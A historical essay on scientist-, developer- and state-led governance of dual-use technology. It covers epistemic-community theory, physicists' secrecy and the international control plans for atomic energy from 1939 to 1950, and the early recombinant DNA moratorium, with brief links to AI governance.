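# Scientists and states in the governance of dual-use technology, from the atomic bomb to AI

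## Scientists, companies and states as governors of dual-use technology

A dual-use technology is a technology, material or body of knowledge that can be used for both benefit and serious harm. Uranium can fuel a power station or a bomb. Methods for studying how a virus spreads can also help someone make it spread more easily. An artificial intelligence (AI) system that finds flaws in software can help people repair them or break in. Since the discovery of nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atoms, in December 1938, scientists who built such technologies have proposed rules for them. Governments adopted some of these proposals, greatly changed others, and dropped many. More recently, the companies that build AI have also written rules for it.

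The makers of a technology can argue that they should set the rules for it because they understand it best. Early in 1939, only a few physicists could have told a minister whether a uranium bomb was worth worrying about. But knowing how a technology works does not settle how much risk other people should bear. Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, made this point in June 1976, when he opened a public hearing on plans at Harvard and MIT to splice genes between organisms. "No one person or group has a monopoly on the interests at stake," he said. The historians Aidinoff and Kaiser recount the hearing in *We've Been Here Before* and side with the mayor. They judge that self-policing by technical experts is never enough to sustain research that deserves the public's trust.

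### Three kinds of governance

In researcher-led governance, scientists propose and largely enforce the rules for their own work. The typical example is a moratorium, an agreed and usually temporary halt to a line of work. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and a few colleagues asked their field to postpone certain gene-splicing experiments, and as far as anyone can know the field complied, according to *Existential Risk and Science Governance* (Sundaram, 2023).

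Developer-led governance means rules that the companies building a technology set for themselves. Companies were making rules long before AI. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) cites research on global business by John Braithwaite and Peter Drahos, who found that states had increasingly become "rule-takers rather than rule-makers". Firms such as Microsoft, Motorola and Boeing shaped the standards that international bodies then imposed on governments. Owners of stem-cell patents could specify in every licence whether the buyer might use the invention for cloning, as the legal scholar Alta Charo told the workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Governance in Theory and Practice* (2018). The weakness of private rules is that firms can choose not to follow them.

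State-led governance means rules that governments make and enforce, alone or by treaty. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, one of the purest examples, gave the government a monopoly on bomb materials and made whole categories of nuclear information secret from the moment anyone thought of it.

Most arrangements combine governance by scientists, companies and states. In the American rules on "dual use research of concern", which took shape between 2012 and 2015, the government defined such research as life-science research whose results someone could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. It also listed 15 agents and toxins, among them the Ebola virus and the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus, and seven kinds of experiment, such as making an agent more transmissible. But the scientist in charge of a project first judged whether the rules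 covered it, and the scientist's institution then reviewed the case. Scientists have also influenced the rules themselves, as in 1976, when US officials issued guidelines for gene splicing that drew heavily on what biologists had recommended at the Asilomar conference the year before.

Sundaram argues that the usual choice between leaving science alone and regulating it from above leaves out most of what steers research, including how scientists train, what their colleagues will tolerate and what funders ask for. Charo called the whole arrangement an "ecosystem", in which she included journals, patent owners and advocacy groups. This description seems right and is a useful reminder that many people and organizations handle a project before anyone could misuse it. But if everything that influences research counts as governance, it becomes hard to say who failed when something goes wrong. Anyone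 using the three narrower categories of scientists, companies and states at least has to ask who wrote a given rule and who can punish a breach of it.

### What scientists do

Scientists who try to govern what they have made do at least five different things.

- They restrain themselves. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked his colleagues to stop publishing results on fission.
- They draft proposals. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, helped to write the 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy.
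- They advise from inside government. Oppenheimer also chaired the General Advisory Committee of the US Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over the nuclear programme from the army.
- They build means of verification, that is, means by which one party checks that another keeps an agreement. In 1958 scientists from East and West met in Geneva to work out how to detect a nuclear test from far away.
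- They appeal to the public. Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell put their names to a manifesto against nuclear war in 1955, and the Pugwash conferences of scientists grew out of it.

These activities require different kinds of power. Self-restraint requires only the consent of colleagues, but it fails if a few of them refuse, and Szilard had no way to enforce his request. An adviser needs a government that keeps listening. In 1954 a security board of the Atomic Energy Commission, which Oppenheimer had advised, held hearings on his loyalty. Verification differs from the others because a government can use a good detector without trusting the politics of the person who built it.

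### Why governments listen to experts

The best-known theory of expert influence comes from the political scientist Peter Haas. In *Introduction* (1992), the opening essay of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, he tries to explain how governments come to coordinate their policies on technical problems. Haas argues that policymakers rely on the knowledge of epistemic communities, his term for networks of experts who share beliefs about causes, tests of validity and a policy aim.

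The theory starts with uncertainty. A government that faces the prospect of nuclear war or a thinning ozone layer often does not know what its own interest is, let alone how to pursue it. The outcome depends on what other governments choose, and nobody can estimate more than part of the consequences. Officials need someone to explain how the problem works and what is likely to follow from each course of action. Raw data and guesses about a rival's intentions will not help much. Officials don't always notice this need, and Haas thinks it often takes a crisis to break their habits. A crisis also leaves leaders unable, for a while, to tell who their allies will be or which position will keep them in power.

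Specialists then supply the advice, but a group of people with the right degrees is not yet an epistemic community. Its members share

1. values that give them a reason to act,
2. beliefs about what causes what in their field,
3. standards for judging whether a claim in that field is sound, and
4. a policy project to which they apply their skills, presumably because they think people will be better off for it.

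Haas classes economists as a whole as a profession, but says the Keynesians among them may form an epistemic community. Unlike a lobby, he argues, an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate if new evidence undermined its members' beliefs about causes. In the politics of whaling, he puts scientists who study whales, managers of the whaling industry and environmental campaigners in separate categories.

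Experts gain lasting influence when they obtain posts in ministries and in the secretariats of international organisations. There they can frame the problem, rule out options and build coalitions for those that remain, whereas an expert whom a minister consults once may sway only one decision. Officials in one country then persuade officials in another, and policies begin to converge. Haas says plainly that he is concerned with the influence of the experts' advice, not its correctness. Readers who use his theory to argue for more deference to scientists tend to forget this.

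Haas himself concedes much of the case against the theory. He accepts that politicians may look for experts who will justify what they already plan to do, and that they can spread the blame if the policy turns out badly. He replies that experts whom a government calls in for political reasons sometimes impose their own views anyway. That may well happen, but it is hard to establish from a single success, because somebody in power chose the experts who succeeded. Most of the research has this weakness. Cross complains that scholars have mainly written single case studies and seldom compared them. The special issue did contain one limiting case, G. John Ikenberry's study of the British and American economists who planned the post-war economy. Haas concluded from it that agreement among experts prevailed only in areas removed from "the political whirl".

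Experts also have interests. Haas admits that a shared faith in scientific method does not protect scientists from political temptation or from pressure by their employers, and earlier studies of American policy had found their influence slight and short-lived. Sundaram suggests that the biologists at Asilomar may likewise have been visibly careful in order to forestall stricter rules from outside. In a note to the published version of *Rethinking epistemic communities twenty years later* (2012), Cross suggests that one can establish motives through long interviews or deduce them from a network's founding documents. That seems optimistic when the people interviewed know that their motives are being judged. Motives are harder still to judge in AI, where many of the leading experts work for the companies that the rules would bind. Cross distinguishes multinational companies, which act from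 self-interest, from epistemic communities, which act from knowledge, but a researcher who owns shares in an AI company and petitions for regulation belongs in both categories.

### The Americans who devised arms control

Emanuel Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* (1992), in the same special issue, illustrates both the theory and the objections to it. It starts from the fact that nobody had experienced a war between two nuclear powers. Leaders had to base their expectations on theories, which a group of Americans supplied. Some were physicists who had worked in wartime laboratories. Others were economists and mathematicians, several of them at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that the US Air Force had set up.

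The career of Jerome Wiesner, an engineer from MIT, followed Haas's steps almost in order. In 1957 he directed the staff of the Gaither study, a government inquiry into how the country could survive a nuclear attack. The work convinced him that no defensive effort, however large, could prevent an enormous loss of life as long as the Soviet Union was ready to match it. He then sat on the President's Science Advisory Committee, where he worked on disarmament. If defences could not save the population and only provoked the other side to build more missiles, it made sense for both sides to limit their defences. The American government adopted the group's ideas as its basis for negotiation, the ideas spread to the Soviet Union, and in 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted defences against missiles.

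The group was less united than Haas's definition would suggest. Adler describes several factions that found common ground against shared rivals. Some of the scientists wanted disarmament and accepted arms control as a temporary measure, so the group shared a policy without fully sharing the values behind it. The selection objection also applies here, because the government could have chosen other experts, including strategists who expected that a country could fight and win a nuclear war. The arms controllers still had a good deal of influence, because somebody had to work the idea out before a president could choose it. It is harder to say whether the treaty needed them. Steve Weber traced superpower cooperation to a role that the two countries had acquired together, as joint custodians of the nuclear order. On that view, they might have reached a similar bargain with different advisers.

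### Expert bodies and what they oversee

When a government wants permanent access to expertise, it sets up a technocratic body, meaning an institution whose authority rests on expertise rather than election. Such a body can have any of four functions, and many have more than one.

An expert body can advise, assess, inspect or decide. Oppenheimer's committee advised, recommending what the government should do. The United Nations panel of scientists on AI has the task of assessing, which means reporting the state of knowledge and leaving recommendations to others. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear plants and checks operators' accounts of their material, a system called safeguards. Under a 1974 US law, local review boards decide whether federally funded research on human subjects can go ahead. Congress did not leave that decision to experts alone, since at least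 one member of each board must represent nonscientific concerns.

Governments give up some of these functions more readily than others. They lose little by creating an advisory committee, because they can easily ignore it. Haas notes that governments generally expect to stay in control even when they delegate authority. Early studies of cooperation on technical matters found that governments were no more willing to give up autonomy in those areas than in security, and became less willing once they noticed the political drawbacks.

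Inspection also requires something to inspect, which in the nuclear case is fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain a bomb's chain reaction. Making it takes large industrial plants, such as those the United States built at Oak Ridge and Hanford during the Second World War.

Proposals for governing AI usually focus on compute, training data or model weights. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run an AI system, measured in chips or in floating-point operations (FLOP). Training data are the text, images and other examples from which the system learns. Model weights are the numbers that training produces. Together with a little code, they make up the AI model, so anyone who copies them has the model. Chips are physical objects that someone can count in a building, while data and weights are files.

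### Three tests of success

People who call a past effort at governance a success may mean different things. They may mean that a government or the scientists' own field adopted the proposal, that the rule stayed in force and the parties kept to it, or that the rule reduced the danger.

Wide membership in a treaty does not show that its members comply with it. The ABM Treaty, signed in 1972, held for thirty years, until the United States withdrew in 2002. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature the same year, is still in force and has nearly universal membership. But it has no formal mechanism for verifying compliance, according to the National Academies, and the Soviet Union, one of its founding parties, secretly ran a huge weapons programme in breach of it.

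The most important test of governance is whether it reduced danger, but this test has the weakest evidence. Adoption is usually documented and inspectors sometimes check compliance, but judging the effect on danger mostly means arguing about what would have happened otherwise. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought a nuclear war, for example, but arms control is only one of many things that might explain this, along with fear, luck and the caution of particular leaders.

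## Physicists and the atomic bomb, 1939–1950

Chemists in Berlin discovered fission about nine months before the Second World War began, and several of the physicists who first worried about a bomb had fled Hitler or Mussolini. Over the next eleven years, physicists tried to keep their results out of print, helped design a world monopoly of uranium, lobbied Congress over who should run the American programme, and advised the president against a rush to build the hydrogen bomb.

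### Keeping results out of print

A neutron that strikes a uranium nucleus can split it and release energy. If the split releases more than one new neutron, and enough of these split other nuclei, a chain reaction follows. In January 1939 nobody knew how many neutrons each split released. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian who had recently moved from England to New York, had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933 and wanted to keep the answer from Germany.

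Szilard had trouble persuading even his friends of the need for secrecy. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), he had told a British professor as early as 1935 that the field needed something like a conspiracy of scientists. The British physicists thought his ideas unworkable and, because he had patented them, suspected him of wanting money. Enrico Fermi, who led the fission experiments at Columbia University, answered Szilard's plea for secrecy with "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being prudent, Szilard by assuming the worst and Fermi by playing down a chain reaction he thought unlikely.

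On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, the leading nuclear physicist in France. In recollections printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard said he had told Joliot that nobody should publish if fission turned out to release neutrons. But in the letter, which survives among the papers of Joliot and Szilard, he wrote only that he might have to send a cable later and that the physicists in New York had reached no definite conclusion. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, mentioning his own work on fission but not secrecy. No cable came for weeks. Joliot and his collaborators Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

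Fermi and Szilard had found the same thing independently. Their papers went to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. A few days later Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, argued for holding the papers back. Fermi disagreed, but he accepted the wish of the majority and asked the journal to wait. When the French note arrived he saw no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that the decisive number was still unpublished. Whether a chain reaction can sustain itself depends on how many neutrons each fission releases on average, and the Columbia group's estimate of about two made it look barely possible. (The true figure is about 2.5.)

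On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist and a friend of Halban's, cabled Paris with a full proposal. Authors would send their papers to journals to establish who had found what first, but the journals would delay printing until there was no reason to fear the consequences. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would meanwhile exchange manuscripts. The scheme removed much of the professional reason for rushing into print. Two prominent British physicists promised their support. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr agreed, although he doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion, and a competing group in Washington also agreed to cooperate.

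Joliot cabled back that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, since a news service had told the American press about the Washington group's work in February. Szilard answered that the neutrons in question were harmless and that the group had since joined the pact. Joliot decided to publish anyway. In a letter later in April, he accepted the principle of an agreement but said that it could work only if it covered every laboratory likely to take up the question. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), the US government's official account of the bomb project, attributed the refusal to a single letter that had already appeared in the *Physical Review*. Weart lists more reasons, which the French scientists later recalled. They thought that a bomb was many years away and feared losing money for nuclear power if rivals published first. They also doubted that everyone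 would keep to an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, only two Central European refugees were promoting.

Joliot had a point that self-censorship depended on wide participation. It largely collapsed when he refused to take part, according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a history from the US Department of Energy. About a month after the first French note, the German physicist Paul Harteck and his assistant wrote to their country's war office to draw its attention to the new physics.

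The second attempt to restrict publication, in 1940, was more successful, and it began with Szilard using publication as a threat. He had written a paper on how to produce a chain reaction in uranium and carbon, and a notice from Tate (1940), the editor of the *Physical Review*, records that the journal received it in February. American officials had done little about the subject for months. Albert Einstein told them that the paper would appear in due course if the government had no interest in it, and they asked Szilard to hold it back. In April the physicist Gregory Breit proposed a committee to control publication to the National Research Council, which advised the government on science. Editors then began sending possibly sensitive papers to referees, who advised whether to print them. The system was still voluntary, but nearly all important American physics papers passed through Tate's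 office, so a few people could now restrict publication without needing the agreement of dozens of laboratories, as Szilard had.

The system had gaps. In June 1940 the *Physical Review* printed the discovery of element 93, the element before plutonium, and British physicists protested. But physicists withheld many other findings that year. Weart's list of those behind the bomb includes the suitability of carbon for a reactor, the use of reactors to make plutonium, and a British calculation that enough of the rare uranium isotope U-235 could be isolated for an explosive. Published work already suggested that a bomb might be possible, but most of the findings that showed how to make one stayed out of print.

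Whether this reduced the danger depends largely on a dispute about graphite, a form of carbon. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a substance that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. At Columbia in the spring of 1940, Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon would work, but did not publish the measurement. In 1941 Walther Bothe measured graphite in Heidelberg and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. The German programme turned to heavy water, which was scarce and came from a single plant in Norway. In the usual account, Germany missed the chance to use a cheap moderator because the Americans withheld Fermi's figure, which would have exposed Bothe's error.

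The lack of this figure may have delayed the German programme, but it was probably not what prevented a German bomb. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, told the army's ordnance office that impurities in the graphite could account for the bad result. Historians of the German programme argue that the army chose heavy water because graphite of the necessary purity looked too expensive. Germany also gave its project far fewer resources than the Americans gave theirs.

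Secrecy could also reveal a weapons project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov searched foreign journals for responses to his own work on fission and noticed that the leading Western scientists had stopped publishing on the subject. He inferred that they were building a bomb and wrote to Stalin. Soviet agents had already been reporting on the British project for months, so Flerov's letter probably confirmed an existing suspicion. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports the researcher Katja Grace's verdict, which seems about right, that Szilard's efforts at secrecy had limited or ambiguous success but probably helped to bring about the later censorship.

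### A world monopoly of dangerous work

After Hiroshima, many people wanted to outlaw the bomb and send inspectors to check that nobody was making one. In January 1946 the American secretary of state, James Byrnes, asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study international control. The committee gave the work to five consultants. David Lilienthal, the head of a large public power agency, chaired the group, which also included J. Robert Oppenheimer and three executives from the telephone, chemical and electrical industries. The consultants also began by considering inspection, but after seven weeks they agreed unanimously that inspection alone could not enforce a ban.

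*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report, starts from the fact that peaceful and military work on atomic energy are the same for much of the way. A reactor built for power can produce plutonium, so an inspector has to judge what the owner means to do with it. The inspector must also know as much as the people being inspected, who may have discovered something they would like to hide. Barnard and colleagues remarked that nobody can look intelligently for a factory without knowing the principle on which it works.

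The consultants thought the human difficulties were even worse. Guarding a single plant that separated uranium isotopes by diffusion would take an estimated 300 inspectors. They would have to check people as well as instruments, keep track of where scientists worked, and probably watch students too. Able people would not want such a job, which the consultants compared to enforcing Prohibition. Every question a foreign inspector asked a citizen would also challenge the good faith of the citizen's government. And a country that suspected its rival of cheating would have a strong reason to cheat too, even if both had started out honest.

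The consultants therefore proposed to change what counted as a violation. An international Atomic Development Authority would own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and thorium, work the mines, run the refineries and the plants that made fissile material, and carry out all research on atomic explosives. No nation could lawfully do any of this. An inspector who found a nationally run uranium mine would not have to ask what the ore was for, because the mine itself would be a violation. The plan depended on the fact that uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, and that rich deposits occur only in special geological conditions. Thorium came under the same rule because, with some uranium to start the process, it can also yield material for a bomb.

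The Authority would do research and build reactors, partly to attract good scientists and partly so that its staff would recognise a new route to the bomb. The consultants did not claim that the Authority could stop a determined government from seizing a plant. The plan would mainly give other countries enough warning to act. The consultants also wanted the plants and stockpiles distributed so that a balance would remain among nations if the system collapsed.

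The United States would give up its knowledge and its plants in stages. Acheson's committee estimated that disclosing only the facts needed to discuss the plan at the United Nations might shorten a capable country's five-year programme by as much as a year. It also noted that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs when negotiations opened, or even when the Authority was established. The United States would decide later when to stop, which required a great deal of trust from the Soviet Union.

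The scheme also had to distinguish "dangerous" from "safe" work. The consultants called an activity dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb: finding the raw material, producing enough plutonium or U-235, and turning these into a weapon. That covered mining, enrichment, plutonium production and research on explosives. Nations and companies could do everything else under licence. The clearest safe cases were small research reactors and radioactive tracers for medicine. Electricity generation was harder to classify, because a large power reactor would contain a lot of fissile material.

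Oppenheimer suggested a way round this, which he called denaturing. The Authority would mix its plutonium or U-235 with another isotope of the same element that spoiled it as an explosive but left it usable as fuel. Chemistry cannot separate isotopes of the same element, so a country that wanted a bomb would need a separation plant like those the Americans had built at Oak Ridge, though smaller. The consultants estimated that a government diverting the fuel from one such reactor might need two or three years to make a few weapons.

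With denaturing, about half of the world's atomic power could be in national or private hands, because for every kilowatt from a "safe" reactor, the Authority would have to generate about another kilowatt in the dangerous reactors that made the fuel. Without it, almost any power reactor of useful size would have counted as dangerous, and the Authority would have owned practically the whole industry. Governments that hoped for cheap electricity would have been much less willing to accept that.

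The consultants wrote that denatured fuel was not safe for all time and that a country could remove the denaturant with enough effort, but the public took this as more reassuring than it was. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project and also sat on Acheson's committee, gathered twelve project scientists to clear up the confusion. In their statement of 9 April, included in the Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), they said that denaturing would in some cases weaken a bomb without preventing it. They thought that building a separation plant and processing enough fuel for a significant number of bombs would take one to three years. But unless others could be reasonably sure that no such plant already existed, they should not count on even one year. Oppenheimer signed, as did Charles Thomas, the chemical executive among the consultants. The admission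 was awkward because the consultants had thought inspectors would be bad at finding hidden plants.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call denaturing a speculative technical fix that history has not borne out, and suggest that people could plausibly have foreseen this at the time. They are right about plutonium, because mixing its isotopes makes a bomb harder to design but not impossible. Their judgement is a little too harsh for uranium, because most power reactors today use uranium with only a few per cent of U-235, too little for a nuclear explosion. But the rest of that fuel is U-238, some of which turns into plutonium inside the reactor, and that plutonium could be used in a bomb.

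### Baruch, Gromyko and the vote

President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier in his seventies, to present an American plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch had authority to shape the policy himself and refused to be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

Baruch kept the Authority but gave much of the mining and refining back to private industry. He demanded swift and certain punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack. He also wanted to abolish the veto in atomic matters, so that none of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council could block the Council's action. His plan would have begun with a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States gave up anything comparable.

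Most of the argument was about the veto, which was probably the least important issue. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the other signatories could go to war with or without a Security Council vote. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann also thought that Baruch was overemphasizing the veto. The survey was a more serious problem. Wallace said that the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. Baruch was asking it to show both before the United States decided whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden American veto.

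The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied on 19 June by proposing a treaty to ban atomic weapons. Countries would destroy their bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect, and each would punish violations under its own laws. The veto would stay. One committee under the Security Council would organise the exchange of atomic information and another would see that countries observed the agreement. Since only the United States had bombs to destroy, it would have disarmed early in return for promises. Lilienthal's consultants had rejected a similar ban in March. Historians believe that Moscow did not expect Washington to accept the treaty and proposed it for propaganda, and perhaps to learn more about the American programme.

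In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could not work without Soviet consent, so the vote did not lead to a treaty. A greatly altered version of the scientists' proposal had become American policy, but because it never came into force, nobody found out whether it would have reduced the danger.

Zaidi and Dafoe argue that several causes were each enough, or nearly enough, to make the plan fail. Any staged plan would favour one side at each stage. Inspection close enough to reassure Washington would have looked to Moscow like a threat to its survival. Many American officials wanted to keep the bomb because they expected to stay ahead for years and the United States had too few troops to defend Europe. Stalin had committed himself to a Soviet bomb after August 1945 and opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet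 soil. By the middle of 1946 the American administration had given up hope and was negotiating for propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better policymaking would probably not have saved the plan, and that only very different circumstances might have, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or a much less expansionist Soviet Union.

Benjamin Boudreaux, whose work Hatz reviews, gives a simpler explanation, that Moscow rejected the plan because it saw an attempt to lock in American dominance. That fits Baruch's version very well, but it leaves open whether the Soviet Union would have accepted the Acheson–Lilienthal plan, which nobody put to it in its original form. The best evidence that it would not is Gromyko's statement, forty years later, that he was certain Stalin would never have given up building his own bomb. One diplomat's memory is weak evidence for a claim about what could not have happened,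 and Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that they had much less historical work to draw on for the Soviet side. Still, most of the obstacles they list would have hindered any American plan, however generous. Baruch's changes made Soviet agreement, already unlikely, even less likely and made the plan easier for Moscow to attack.

### Experts outside the inner circle

The same history gives mixed evidence on what experts can do. The most detailed plan of the period could hardly have been written without scientists, because some of the people working on it knew little or nothing about atomic energy when they started. Oppenheimer taught them the physics, led the drafting, and brought in ideas from the atomic scientists' movement that had formed after Hiroshima. For a few weeks in 1946, he had the kind of influence that Peter Haas's theory of epistemic communities predicts.

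Truman's appointment of Baruch caught the scientists unprepared, as had the news of a Soviet spy ring in February and March 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute this to the scientists' distance from power. Truman and his inner circle made the decisions, and that circle included no scientists. Oppenheimer had spoiled his chances of joining it at a private meeting with Truman in October 1945, after which Truman called him a "cry-baby scientist" and kept him away from policymaking. George Kennan, the State Department's best-known analyst of the Soviet Union, met some of the atomic scientists in August 1946 and reported that they were as politically innocent as "six-year-old maidens".

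Scientists who had been dismissed as naive were nevertheless right about the most important question, how soon the Soviet Union could build a bomb. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, warned that other countries could catch up within four years. Reports by other scientists in 1944 and 1945 also expected a Soviet bomb within a few years. Groves usually estimated twenty years. His estimate rested mainly on his belief that he could corner the world's high-grade uranium, but critics could not examine it because he treated that effort as a state secret. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

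Groves's secrecy also misled his own side. In January 1946 military planners listed seventeen Soviet cities as targets and calculated that they needed 98 atomic bombs, with another 98 in reserve. At the end of that year the United States had about seven. Zaidi and Dafoe describe the 196 bombs in one place as a requirement and in another as the stock the planners believed they had. Either way, the planners did not know how many bombs they had. Truman was visibly shocked in 1947 when Lilienthal told him how few there were. Some of the officials who defended the American monopoly were relying on a force that barely existed, and scientists with no access to the figures could not correct them.

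### Who would run the American programme

The scientists did much better in Congress, which took up the May–Johnson bill in October 1945. The army supported the bill, which would have given the military considerable influence over atomic energy. Bush, Conant and Oppenheimer also backed it, but most rank-and-file scientists did not. Between October and December, about thirty of them went to Washington to meet politicians, write articles and speak on the radio. In December, Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill for civilian control.

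Some participants in this fight took unexpected positions on secrecy. Groves had supported publishing Smyth's account of the bomb project in August 1945 because he wanted to justify the project's cost and set limits on what people could say publicly. Szilard, who had fought the army's secrecy rules, now complained that the book revealed too much, because this helped discredit military management. He had reason to complain, since the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies of a translation.

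When the spy ring became news in February 1946, public opinion shifted towards military control, and Truman withdrew his support for civilian control. McMahon's bill survived with amendments that gave the military a formal role, and Truman signed it as the Atomic Energy Act in August. The Act put the civilian Atomic Energy Commission in charge of the whole programme, including the bombs, and its secrecy rules satisfied many people who had wanted a soldier to run it. The scientists had allies in Congress in this campaign and did not need any foreign government to agree.

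The commission ran the programme until the mid-1970s, but civilian control did not prevent a build-up of weapons. The American and Soviet arsenals together grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959. The historian Barton Bernstein found that in 1946 American scientists put far more energy and thought into civilian control than into analysing the plans for international control. As a result, the scientists who supported the Acheson–Lilienthal plan gave it too little criticism, including on denaturing.

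### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet atomic test of 1949, the Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired, whether the United States should rush to develop a hydrogen bomb. This weapon would use a fission explosion to set off fusion, the joining of light nuclei, and its power would have no obvious upper limit.

The committee met at the end of October, and all eight members present advised against an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. They argued that no design was sure to work and that the attempt would use up reactor capacity that could otherwise make plutonium for ordinary atomic bombs, of which the committee wanted more. They also objected on moral and strategic grounds, arguing that a bomb of unlimited power would be useful mainly for killing the populations of large cities and that the American atomic arsenal was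 already enough to answer a Soviet hydrogen bomb.

The scientists who opposed building the hydrogen bomb disagreed over how binding the refusal should be. Conant, Oppenheimer and four others wanted the United States never to build it. Fermi and Isidor Rabi condemned the weapon in even stronger language, but tied American restraint to a pledge that other countries would be invited to share. They thought such a pledge could work without inspectors, because instruments could very probably detect another country's test from a distance, as American instruments had just done with the Soviet atomic test.

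Three of the five atomic energy commissioners also opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. But the physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence, the military chiefs and Senator McMahon pressed for it, and on 31 January 1950 Truman announced that work would go ahead. Truman could overrule his advisers without showing that they were wrong, and other eminent physicists were ready to give him different advice.

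The committee had judged the technology of 1949 correctly, since the design Teller favoured then did not work. In 1951 he and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found one that did. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable weapon in November 1955. American restraint would probably not have prevented the Soviet weapon. Soviet physicists had been studying such a bomb since the 1940s. Andrei Sakharov, one of them and later a campaigner against the arms race, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have seen an American renunciation as a trick or a sign of weakness. The test ban that Fermi and Rabi had in mind would at least have shown within a few years whether Sakharov was right.

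## Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar conference

The biologists who learned to combine the DNA of different species in the early 1970s publicly warned that their work could cause an accident, whereas Szilard had asked physicists to hide their results from an enemy. Three years after the biologists' first letter on the subject, the US government made a version of their proposals a condition of its research grants.

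### What the biologists feared

Recombinant DNA is DNA from different sources that has been joined in a test tube. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) describes a typical experiment. The biologist starts with a vector, a small piece of DNA that can copy itself inside a cell. The vector is often a plasmid, a ring of DNA that a bacterium carries separately from its chromosome. An enzyme cuts the ring open and leaves "sticky" ends. The foreign DNA, which can come from any living species, is given matching ends so that the two pieces join. Another enzyme then seals them. The biologist puts the combined ring into a host cell, usually a bacterium, which copies the foreign genes as it multiplies.

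The most common host was *Escherichia coli*, which lives in the human gut and exchanges genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. A gene for antibiotic resistance, or one from a tumour-causing virus, might pass from a flask to a laboratory worker and then spread. The biologist Sydney Brenner warned that accidents in this field, unlike road accidents, are "self-replicating and could also be contagious" (Cobb, 2025, *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*).

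Paul Berg, at Stanford, was joining other DNA to that of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in newborn laboratory animals. Robert Pollack, a biologist at Cold Spring Harbor in New York, objected to Berg's planned work because he feared for the staff if the product got into *E. coli*. Berg put off further experiments because he could not be sure his staff were safe, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. He also knew that many people now working with viruses were biochemists, who treated viruses as chemical reagents and were not used to a microbiologist's precautions. In January 1973 he held a first conference on laboratory hazards at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast.

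By that summer Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had put a plasmid carrying a gene for resistance to the antibiotic tetracycline into *E. coli*, and the gene worked. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson 1982), a history written for Congress, records that scientists at a conference in New Hampshire then voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to consider the risks. The academy's president asked Berg for advice.

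### The pause and the conference

Berg gathered a small group at MIT in April 1974, and *Science* published their appeal on 26 July with eleven signatures. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) asked scientists worldwide to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. They also asked for a halt to linking the DNA of animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. They wanted the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US agency that paid for most of this research, to appoint a committee to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that scientists might have to abandon some worthwhile experiments.

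Many scientists protested, but the field observed the pause. Time's *Doomsday* compared the appeal with the physicists' appeal of 1939. Berg's group had an easier task than Szilard. *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (Clark, 2025) points out that only a handful of laboratories could do the work, and Cohen and Boyer, who had done the first cloning experiment, signed the appeal themselves. The pause applied to particular experiments and left scientists free to publish what they had already found. It was also due to end with a meeting, so opponents knew they would soon have a chance to argue their case.

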